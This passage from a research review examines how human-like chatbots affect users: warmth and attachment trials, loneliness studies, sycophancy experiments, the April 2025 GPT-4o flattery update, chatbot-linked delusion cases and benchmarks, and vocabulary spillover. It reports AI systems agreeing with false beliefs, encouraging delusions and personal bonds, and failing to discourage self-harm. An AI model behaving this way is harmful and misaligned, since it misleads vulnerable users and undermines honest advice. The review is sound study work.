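number needed to harm = 1 / (rate with exposure − rate without it) = 1 / (0.254 − 0.210) ≈ 23

Among 23 people who use the warm AI for a month, about six would show the pattern, and about five of those six would have shown it with the cold AI too. Compared with political discussion with a cold AI, emotional conversation with a warm one raised the rate from roughly 18% to 27%, a number needed to harm of 11. Emotional conversation with a warm AI is also the combination closest to how people use companion apps.

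One in 23 would be a very large number of people among millions of users, but "harm" is a strong word for what the researchers counted. They classified people by the direction of their trends, not the size, so the 23% includes someone whose liking fell slightly while their sadness rose slightly. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how many people became addicted. The statistical evidence for the effect of warmth is also modest. The p-value was 0.025 in a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, and a two-sided test would have put the result right at the usual threshold of 0.05.

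### No lasting benefit, and a change in beliefs

The warm AI did not improve emotional or social health compared with the cold one, so the trial found no gain in well-being that might make a strong attachment worth having. Kirk and colleagues calculated scores for both from measures of depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being taken before and after the month. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a tiny average effect in either direction. For social health, the interval ran from −0.02 to 0.10.

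The warm AI improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points on average, but this effect shrank over the month. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). Compared with people who had only one session with the AI, the emotional group was no worse off and the political group was slightly better off. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations may have taken up time people could have used better, rather than harming them directly. Because they did not randomise people between the two trials, this remains a hypothesis.

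These averages come from a general sample of adults and could conceal serious harm to a few, including people whose delusions a chatbot reinforces.

A month of conversations with the warm AI also changed what people believed about AI in general. They rated AI assistants 11 points higher on seeming conscious, and 4.9 points higher on actually being conscious, having feelings and being aware of themselves. Most participants still did not believe that AI is conscious. The shift in beliefs about actual consciousness was modest, but it came from only five to ten minutes of conversation a day. It did not appear a month after a single session, so short experiments would miss it.

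### Studies in which companions helped

The absence of a lasting benefit seems to conflict with earlier research. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues had people chat with an AI companion every day for a week and rate their loneliness before and after each chat. Loneliness scores averaged 36.6 before a chat and about 7.6 points lower afterwards. Participants had expected a smaller improvement. The journal version (2026) also reports an experiment in which interacting with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with a person.

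Those results are compatible with the month-long trial. A score taken right after a chat measures immediate relief, and Kirk and colleagues also found that mood improved then. People can feel this relief every day for a week without any lasting improvement. Loneliness did fall gradually over De Freitas's week-long study, but it also fell in the comparison group, possibly because the daily check-ins themselves felt caring.

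Users' own accounts are more favourable still. Guingrich and Graziano surveyed 82 regular Replika users in early 2023, who rated its effect on their social interactions at an average of 5.16, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is very helpful. The 135 non-users surveyed expected a relationship with a companion chatbot to be harmful. Neither group is a good guide, because the non-users were imagining something they had not tried, and the users came from an online forum for Replika enthusiasts, where people who had given up on the app in disappointment were unlikely to be.

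In a later randomised trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, the same two researchers (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the groups. But fewer than 80 people per group finished, so the trial could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.45 or more and could have missed a small benefit or harm.

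Even in this trial, people who anthropomorphised Replika more tended to report that it had helped their relationships, but anthropomorphism was not linked to their scores on a separate measure of social health. People who like their chatbot may credit it with improvements that didn't happen, which is another reason to be careful with testimony from enthusiasts.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion chatbot Replika. This is some evidence against the claim that companion chatbots are inherently addictive. But the researchers had assigned Replika to people who hadn't sought it out, and people who choose a companion themselves may find it much harder to give up.

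### Comparison groups

Whether an AI companion seems to work in a trial depends heavily on what the comparison group does. In a trial published in 2026, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia had 296 new students either text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with an AI or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). The chatbot did no better than the journal, even though the researchers had designed it to be an ideal supportive friend.

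A chatbot may still help someone who would otherwise spend the evening alone. But new students are surrounded by other people who also want friends, and a stranger in the same year might become one. That chance may explain some of the advantage of texting a person, and it would be smaller for a housebound widower, for example.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, reports the largest trial involving a company's own product. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. On average, people ended the month very slightly less lonely but also socialising slightly less.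 The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the change of season could have caused either shift.

Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers accounted for their initial levels of loneliness and dependence. This is the trial's most worrying result, but randomisation doesn't establish that longer use caused it, because participants chose how long to talk. Someone who quarrelled with a friend in the second week might both feel lonelier and talk with ChatGPT more. Dependence was also low after the first week, averaging 1.45 on a five-point scale.

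Among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, those who used voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, and people disclosed more about themselves in text. These results don't fit the idea that a more human-like AI always creates stronger bonds. But people given the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. If extra time does make people lonelier, voice could harm them by keeping them talking longer, and a comparison of users with equal time would miss that harm.

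The findings on conversation topics also appear to conflict because the trials made different comparisons. Kirk and colleagues found that people relied more on the AI after emotional conversations than after debates about policy. In the ChatGPT trial, Fang and colleagues found less dependence after conversations on set personal questions than after conversations on anything the user liked. People may become more dependent on an AI when they choose the subject.

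### Loneliness at the start and the length of the study

Lonely people have more room to improve, so a companion might help them while doing nothing for the average adult. Their loneliness scores can also improve without any help. People who join a study during an unusually bad week will probably be having a more ordinary one when the study ends, an effect called regression to the mean. In the ChatGPT trial, people who were very lonely at the start tended to report less loneliness at the end, but those who had socialised most at the start also tended to socialise less, as expected from regression to the mean. Without a comparison group, researchers studying lonely people can easily mistake this effect for a benefit of the companion.

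Wanting company may matter more than being lonely. In the Replika trial, people who said they wanted company or someone to talk to anthropomorphised the chatbot more (a correlation of 0.40), but people who were lonelier on the first day did not. This is consistent with Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's theory that wanting company leads people to see machines as human. Chronically lonely people may have stopped wanting company because they have come to distrust others.

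The year-long studies are less encouraging than the short ones. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in 2026, Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. Increased social use of chatbots predicted more emotional isolation later, measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says it is intuitive that lonely people turn to AI, and more surprising that this might make them lonelier. The evidence that AI use makes people lonelier is the weaker of the two, and the researchers describe their analysis as exploratory.

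*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for conversations with invented characters, for an average of 12 months. People who used it intensively at the start were more likely to be using it for companionship a year later, which fits the idea that a habit can turn into a relationship. Those who remained heavily engaged had lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with other people in person.

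The estimated effect of chatbot use on well-being through lost time with people is very small. Each standard deviation of more intense chatbot use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation less time with people went with about 0.15 standard deviations lower well-being. Multiplying these gives a difference in well-being of about 0.025 standard deviations. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use, time with people and later well-being in the same survey. Someone who becomes depressed may withdraw from friends first and turn to a chatbot afterwards. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants returned, and those who had done especially well or badly may be missing.

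A Stanford University (2026) account of related research on chatbot users reports that intense use was associated with low well-being among people with small social networks, most strongly when companionship was their main reason for using a chatbot. These users, whom companion apps are supposed to help, seem to fare worst. But they are also the most likely to have been unhappy before they started, so the finding is better evidence of who needs attention than of how the apps affect them.

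Together, the studies suggest relief within minutes, no average benefit after weeks and slightly lower well-being after a year. But some are experiments and others are surveys, and no trial has randomly assigned people to an AI companion for a year. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* and judged that the evidence for companions lastingly reducing loneliness is still emerging. They found stronger evidence that chatbots designed for therapy relieve symptoms in the short term, so findings about companion apps may not apply to every emotional use of AI.

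### What short-term ratings reward

Relationship-seeking could spread through AI products without anyone intending to make users attached. Companies refine language models partly by asking people which of two replies they prefer. They train a second program to predict these preferences, then adjust the model so its replies get high predicted ratings. Li and colleagues note that this method can amplify supportive language and deference. People usually give their ratings after brief, isolated exchanges, which is when warmth is most appealing. If training had rewarded engagement based on first impressions in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm AI would have had an 11-point advantage, almost three times its advantage after a month.

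This is more troubling because appeal and attachment both peaked at about the same moderate level of warmth. Training only for the most appealing manner would therefore tend to stop where attachment was strongest. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) likewise warns that training for short-term preferences may select for such features.

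Models became more relationship-seeking from 2023 to 2025. The researchers had GPT-4.1 score the replies of 100 models released in that period to the same 100 prompts, and scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year on a scale from 1 to 10. The median model released in 2025 matched a dial setting of about 0.28, more than halfway from the unsteered Llama model to the setting with the strongest attachment. Using *INTIMA*, a set of tests for companion-like behaviour, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2026) conclude that such behaviour emerges in general-purpose models when companies train them to follow instructions. They also found that models did less to maintain boundaries as users appeared more vulnerable.

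This evidence doesn't prove that short-term ratings caused the trend. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) argues that emotional reliance emerges from training that rewards responses people perceive as warm and empathic, but it synthesizes existing research and doesn't test the claim. Companies also deliberately choose warm personalities that they expect customers to like, as Meta did with Big sis Billie. A direct test would train one copy of a model on ratings from first conversations and another on ratings from people who had used it for a month, then compare how relationship-seeking the two became.

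Training an AI on ratings collected after a month of use would probably still push it towards warmth, though less strongly, because people found the warm AI 4 points more engaging even in the twentieth session. Training on helpfulness ratings alone would have created almost no such pressure, because people found the warm and cold versions equally helpful throughout.

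## Agreement and flattery that reinforce a user's own views

In most persuasion experiments, a chatbot argues against what a person thinks. A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them, which may make them more confident in their views and more likely to act on them. Sycophancy is hardest to detect in personal matters, because a user can't look up the answer to a question like whether it was fair to leave a friend out of a holiday.

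### How agreement can build on itself

Suppose a woman suspects her brother of turning their parents against her, and tells a chatbot. The chatbot replies that her suspicion makes sense. She takes this as the view of an outsider with no stake in the family, so she becomes more confident. In her next message she writes that she knows what he is doing, and lists examples. The chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, which now contains a more one-sided account, so it agrees more firmly. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) calls this loop "bidirectional belief amplification".

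Most of the loop doesn't require the agent to seem human. Models learn to agree partly because people give higher ratings to replies that support their existing beliefs, much as they give higher short-term ratings to warm replies. The replies become firmer because a language model adapts to the text it receives. The woman might grow more confident just by writing out the case against her brother, even if she got no reply.

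A human-like manner could matter most when she interprets the reply. If a search page repeated her own words, she would hardly count that as a second opinion, but a fluent answer looks like one. However, she might also trust the chatbot because it is a machine, with no feelings about her family and no side to take.

How much the reply should change her mind depends on how likely the chatbot was to agree if she was wrong:

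odds of being right after the reply = odds before × (chance of agreement if right / chance of agreement if wrong)

Suppose a user is 50% confident that she is right about something. If a frank friend agrees with her 80% of the time when she is right and 30% of the time when she is wrong, the friend's agreement should raise her confidence to 73%. A chatbot that agrees 90% of the time when she is right and 85% of the time when she is wrong should raise it only to 51%. If she gives the chatbot's agreement as much weight as the friend's, and counts three agreeing replies as three separate opinions, her confidence will reach 95% when the replies justify no more than 54%. She could make the same mistake with a flattering person.

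### Advice about quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On ordinary requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. This seems to mean percentage points, because the researchers describe the figure as the difference from 39%. That would put the models' rate at about 87%. These rates exclude replies that took no clear position, which were the majority for a typical model.

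The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. Random guessing would have given about the same result, so we can't tell from this figure alone whether the models were flattering the writers or judging poorly. The high rate on ordinary requests makes flattery the more likely explanation. When users described harmful or dishonest acts, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a piece of work, the models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a clear position.

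Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, which they reported in a 2025 preprint. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum. They read either a reply that took their side or one that agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. In the third, people discussed a real quarrel of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. The table shows the difference that the sycophantic version made, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

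| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined quarrel, with a human-like or machine-like tone (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, with a supposed human or AI adviser (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Willingness to repair the relationship included willingness to apologise, try to improve the situation and change one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the quarrel, and 50% apologised or admitted fault after sycophantic advice, compared with 75% after critical advice. They still rated the sycophantic advice as better. In the live chat, participants rated their likelihood of using the model again for similar questions 13% higher with the sycophantic version.

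These differences don't show how much flattery raises people's confidence, because no group received neutral advice. The critical version may have lowered confidence instead. Cheng and colleagues note that people often read neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral group hard to create. The researchers also measured intentions right after the advice and did not check whether anyone later apologised. Less willingness to apologise is not always a bad outcome either, since people in the live chat brought ambiguous disputes from their own lives, and some may have had nothing to apologise for.

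Advice in the tone of a close friend changed people's judgement of the quarrel no more than the same advice in a machine-like tone. People trusted the adviser more when they thought a human had written the advice, but this made no significant difference to how much the advice influenced them.

Perceived objectivity seems to matter more. Sycophancy had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser objective, and participants often described the flattering model as "fair" or "honest". But the researchers did not experimentally vary whether people saw the adviser as objective, and people may call an adviser objective because they like its verdict.

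### What warmth does to a model

In that experiment, a friendly tone made no difference when the advice stayed the same. But training a model to be friendlier can also change its advice. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real chatbot conversations to be warmer while keeping their meaning, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions with checkable answers.

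The warm models' error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points. The original models had been wrong between 4% and 35% of the time on these tasks. These average rises are lower than the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract.

The gap widened in situations where a kind person might hesitate to correct someone. The warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points above the originals' when users said they were sad, and 11 points above when users stated a wrong answer as their own belief. In one example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model's reply offers sympathy and agrees.

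To check whether any further training would have caused the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same replies. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also kept nearly all of their general knowledge and mathematical ability, apart from the smallest one, which lost 8.6 points on a knowledge test. Many of their wrong answers therefore don't seem to come from a lack of knowledge. A company that ran only standard ability tests could easily miss the change.

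The researchers suggest that models may learn the connection from human writing, where people often soften or withhold the truth to be kind. If so, training on examples of warm disagreement, such as a good therapist can offer, might weaken it. Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, had smaller and less consistent effects. However, Kirk and colleagues' steering dial also made a model more sycophantic as it became warmer.

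Making a model more human-like can therefore reinforce users' views even if they ignore its tone, because a warmer model agrees with more false beliefs and that agreement influences users. No experiment has yet tested this whole sequence. Ibrahim and colleagues tested models without human users, and Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the advice but not its content.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

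OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company discovered only afterwards that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

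The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward for replies that got a thumbs-up from users. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not publish an experiment that separated their effects.

Before the release, automated tests had looked good and a small group of users had liked the new version, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable results, and it chose the results. Cheng's experiments suggest that users' approval was a poor guide because people prefer the model that takes their side.

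OpenAI failed to foresee that this update would make GPT-4o more sycophantic, although its staff had discussed sycophancy in the model for some time and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. The company also admitted that it had not focused on how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

OpenAI found it harder to withdraw GPT-4o altogether than to withdraw the update. It removed the model when it introduced GPT-5 but brought it back after some paying customers objected, according to OpenAI (2026), which announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT users chose it each day, yet more than 20,000 people signed petitions, according to The Decoder. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that some users loved the model and that it was harming others.

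### Delusions in long conversations

Journalists have reported that some people developed delusions while using chatbots intensely, for example that the chatbot was conscious or that their conversations had divine significance. The press often calls this "AI psychosis". *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, stresses that the term is not an established diagnosis and that the evidence can't show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

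Dohnány and colleagues compare this reinforcement to *folie à deux*, in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. They argue that people with psychosis are especially vulnerable because they may form firm beliefs on little evidence, and that isolated people may use chatbots more. They also ran 300 simulations in which two copies of GPT-4o-mini talked for ten turns about a worrying event at work. One copy played a user with some degree of paranoia, and the other played a chatbot with one of six personas. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other.

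This shows that the loop can occur in text, but not that it makes people ill. No humans took part, and some of the chatbot personas had instructions to reinforce paranoia. Dohnány and colleagues also acknowledge little direct evidence that seeing a chatbot as human makes people more susceptible.

Case reports describe real illness in detail, but they often leave the cause unclear. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. They attribute the episode itself to substance use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media contained coded messages for him. He began to spend most evenings with a chatbot after his doctors had diagnosed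 psychosis and prescribed medication.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a third case, in which a 13-year-old girl came to hospital with delusions of grandeur after exchanging thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. The chatbot's replies had suggested that she had supernatural powers. This looks more like the feared pattern than the earlier cases do, but she also had a fever, had not slept for a week and was confused at times, so a physical illness could have contributed.

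Chat logs can show what a chatbot wrote before someone became ill, but not whether the person would have become ill anyway or how many others had similar conversations and stayed well. Larger collections have the same limitation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied 19 people who volunteered because they felt that chatbots had harmed them, and it excluded logs without signs of delusion.

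In the best-known estimate of scale, OpenAI found possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania in 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, which Shah and Morrin put at about 560,000 people. That figure includes people who show such signs for any reason, and many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would be psychotic or manic in any week even if chatbots had no effect on them.

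Clinical records give a much smaller number. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at a medical centre in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose psychosis appeared to have worsened through chatbot use. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these patients and had triggered symptoms in only three who were previously healthy.

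For 17 of the 28 (61%), this was a first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of psychotic patients who had used AI harmlessly, so people may be most vulnerable early in the illness. But 25 of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication, so few were new to psychiatric care.

The true number of cases at the centre was probably higher, because the search could find only those that clinicians had written down. Bergson and colleagues say that their estimate converges with OpenAI's, but theirs is the share of psychiatric patients affected over more than three years, while OpenAI's is the share of ChatGPT users with possible symptoms in one week.

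The records are also only weak evidence that GPT-4o in particular was responsible. Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after its release in May 2024, but that period covered about 57% of the months studied. Chatbot use was also growing, and clinicians had probably become more likely to ask about it. So far, the evidence better supports the idea that chatbots worsen an existing or emerging illness than the idea that they make healthy people psychotic.

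### Whether newer models flatter less

Models can disagree with their users and talk them out of false beliefs, as the experiments on conspiracy theories showed. But researchers had told those models to argue, and ordinary users rarely ask for that. Flattery also may not always strengthen users' opinions. It did not predict opinion change in the voice experiment by Frantzi and colleagues.

Companies have also had time to respond since the GPT-4o update. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 589 excerpts from the chatbot conversations of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. The newer models replied in place of the original chatbot, and a language model then judged whether each reply showed behaviour linked to delusions.

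| Behaviour in replies | GPT-4o, tested again | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encouraging delusions | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Sycophancy | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Encouraging a personal bond | 36.0% | 11.1% |

The original replies are a misleading baseline because Moore and colleagues deliberately selected excerpts in which the chatbot behaved badly. These replies scored far worse than the new ones, with 86.2% encouraging delusions, so even GPT-4o, which had written most of the originals, looked much better on a second attempt. Comparing GPT-4o's new replies with GPT-5.4's avoids this problem and still shows a large improvement.

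But progress has been uneven. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which encouraged delusions in 32.3% of replies. xAI's Grok 4.20 without extended reasoning encouraged them in about 70%. Among Anthropic's models, the small Haiku 4.5 encouraged a personal bond in 13.6% of replies, and the larger Opus 4.7 did so in 27.0%.

A model with little sycophancy can still fail a user in danger. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, had the lowest sycophancy score, at 9.9%, but discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5.0% of the relevant replies. GPT-5.4 did so in 63.2%.

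Longer conversations made several chatbot behaviours worse. When Moore and colleagues included 350 earlier messages, chatbots failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. Tests with short conversations may therefore miss the people who most need protection. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 paper on chatbot safety, describes a minority of users who drift into delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, usually without a single tipping point.

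The scores are approximate. The judge was GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, and in earlier work the method matched human judgements about 78% of the time. The results don't cover models released later in 2026.

More importantly, the test can't show whether GPT-5.4 would have prevented any of these delusions. Each message in the excerpts came from a person who had already been reading the original chatbot's replies. If the chatbot had disagreed from the start, that person might have reconsidered or looked for another chatbot that agreed.

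## How people come to speak to and treat one another

Spillover occurs when interacting with AI changes how a person later treats other people, or affects people who never used the AI. For example, a woman whose chatbot assured her that she was right in a quarrel may never apologise to her friend, who may never have used a chatbot. In *We need to focus more on the social effects of AI* (2023), Nicholas Christakis, who directs the Human Nature Lab at Yale University, gives the example of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. It answers a brusque "Alexa: weather!" as readily as a polite request, and he worries that young children who grow up with it may conclude that this is a normal way to talk to people. He gives no measurements of children's manners.

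In the Alexa example, people practise a habit with AI and carry it over to humans. Spillovers could also occur through imitation, as when people pick up words a chatbot uses often. Using AI may also change what people expect of each other. Christakis mentions users of dating apps who enjoy flirting with a virtual partner more than going on a date, which leaves fewer people for everyone else to meet. AI may even change a group's norms, so that members who never interact with it behave differently because the others do. None of these effects requires the AI to seem human, and few experiments have tested whether seeming human makes a difference.

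### Words that spread into speech

Changes in vocabulary are the easiest of these effects to measure, because early versions of ChatGPT overused some unusual words. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) found that when GPT-3.5 revised scientific abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained "delve" rose about 380-fold.

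Words like this have since become more common in print. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compares news writing from 2020–2021 with that from 2023–2024. Words associated with AI became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight, with an average rise of 15.1%, while comparable words fell by 4.5%. But journalists may have published text written by chatbots, so the rise doesn't necessarily show that anyone's own vocabulary has changed.

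Unscripted speech largely avoids this problem because people can't paste a chatbot's words into a live conversation. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, examined 22.1 million words from science and technology podcasts, about half from before 2022 and half from after. Use of 20 AI-associated words rose by a weighted average of roughly 23%, compared with a statistically insignificant 3% for their synonyms. Use of "surpass" and "boast" more than doubled, while "crucial" and "realm" became significantly rarer. They leave open whether AI caused the overall rise or the language was changing anyway.

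Yakura and colleagues tried to settle this with 824,634 podcast episodes, screened for spontaneous speech and running to April 2026 in the latest version of their paper. For each word, they estimated how common it would have been if ChatGPT had never appeared. This estimate, called a synthetic control, combines other words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses, weighted so that together they match the word's popularity over the six years before ChatGPT's release. The estimated effect of ChatGPT is any gap that opened after the release between the word's actual popularity and the synthetic control.

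In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was 44% more common than its synthetic control between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The estimates for education and business podcasts were smaller and less certain, and sports podcasts showed no rise. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though the evidence was strong for only 13 words. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out earlier, they found no comparable rise, so a long-running trend is an unlikely explanation.

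Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, and in the latest six months of data the word was 35% less common than expected across podcasts in general. By then it had become notorious as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models had stopped overusing it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common, perhaps because fewer speakers associated them with AI.

Podcasts can't show how an individual speaker picked up a word, so Yakura and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment with 496 people. Each person played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23%. Only 3% of participants had noticed a pattern in its vocabulary.

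The researchers randomised the chatbot's words but not how human it seemed. They compare the size of the effect to the influence people have on each other's word choice in conversation, but a much plainer program might have had the same influence. Saying "mug" instead of "cup" is harmless, but Yakura and colleagues raise the more serious possibility that people also absorb a chatbot's associations and patterns of thought without noticing, though they did not test this.

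### Simple bots in human groups

Christakis and his colleague Hirokazu Shirado studied how machines change how people in a group treat each other. Unlike chatbots, their bots couldn't talk, and they followed only a rule or two.

Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruited 4,000 people for 230 online games. Each game had a network of 20 players, and in most games three of them were bots. Players picked one of three colours and tried to differ from all their neighbours, but could see only those neighbours' colours. Their pay depended on how quickly the whole network was free of clashes. Groups often got stuck when a clash remained but no player could improve matters alone. Someone then had to make a move that looked bad to free the others.

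The most helpful bots made a random move 10% of the time and were placed where they had many neighbours. Groups with these bots finished in a median of 103 seconds, compared with 232 seconds for groups of humans alone. People also got stuck with each other less often, even in parts of the network with no direct link to a bot. None of the other eight combinations of randomness and position made a significant difference. In a further experiment with 340 people, the helpful bots worked about as well when players knew they were playing with bots.

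The colour game tests coordination, because everyone wants the same outcome. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) studied generosity in 1,024 people, split into 64 groups of 16. In each of 30 rounds, players could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents, or keep their money. The group did best if everyone paid, but each player could earn more by letting the others pay. Players occasionally had a chance to add or drop a neighbour, and some bots gave them extra chances.

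| What the bots did | Cooperated in first round | Cooperated in last round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No bots in the group | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Offered links to generous players | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Offered random changes of neighbour | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Offered to cut links with selfish players | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Bots that only set a good example, by paying in every round, did little to stop the usual decline in generosity, so imitation alone does not explain why other bots succeeded. The successful bots changed who played with whom. Once people could drop selfish neighbours more easily, generosity became safer and more of them chose it. Bots that offered links to generous players also gave selfish players new people to exploit, which discouraged the generous ones.

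The experiment is much better evidence that bots can make people more generous than that they can make them selfish. In the least cooperative groups, the bots were generous and nearly a third of the people were still cooperating at the end. Cooperation in groups without bots ended less than 5 percentage points higher. These results fall short of Christakis's later claim that a few "free-riding" bots could drive groups to stop cooperating altogether. People in the same group also influence each other, so the 1,024 participants amount to only eight independent groups per condition.

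These bots had no human-like manner, but players in most groups weren't told about them and could have mistaken them for people. In additional groups, the researchers identified the bots to players, and the bots that helped people drop selfish neighbours still increased cooperation. Machines may therefore not need to pass as human to change how a group behaves.

### A robot that shows weakness

What a machine says can also affect how people talk to each other. In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (2020), Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo, Christakis and colleagues had 153 people play a railway-building game in teams of three, each with a small humanoid robot as a fourth member. They assigned each team to one of three conditions, in which the robot followed each of the 30 rounds with a vulnerable remark (such as admitting a mistake or joking), a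 neutral remark about the task, or silence.

People with the vulnerable robot talked for an average of 254 seconds during the game, about twice as long as those with the neutral robot (124) or the silent one (120). Most of the extra talk was between humans. Across all the teams in each condition, people spoke to their human teammates for 178 minutes with the vulnerable robot and 83 minutes with the neutral one. People with the vulnerable robot also described their teams as more positive and more fun, but not more supportive.

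This experiment did vary a human-like cue, since only the robot's remarks changed. Everyone knew it was a robot, so the cue worked without deception. However, a joke or a confession gives teammates more to talk about than a comment on the task does, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of apparent vulnerability. Traeger and colleagues also recorded people only while the robot was with them, so the study doesn't show whether participants were more open with anyone afterwards.

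### Learning a machine's bias

People can learn a machine's errors and then apply them to other people. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes an experiment that began with a small human error. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. They answered "sad" 53% of the time, although the correct figure was 50%. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it classified the sets as sad 65% of the time.

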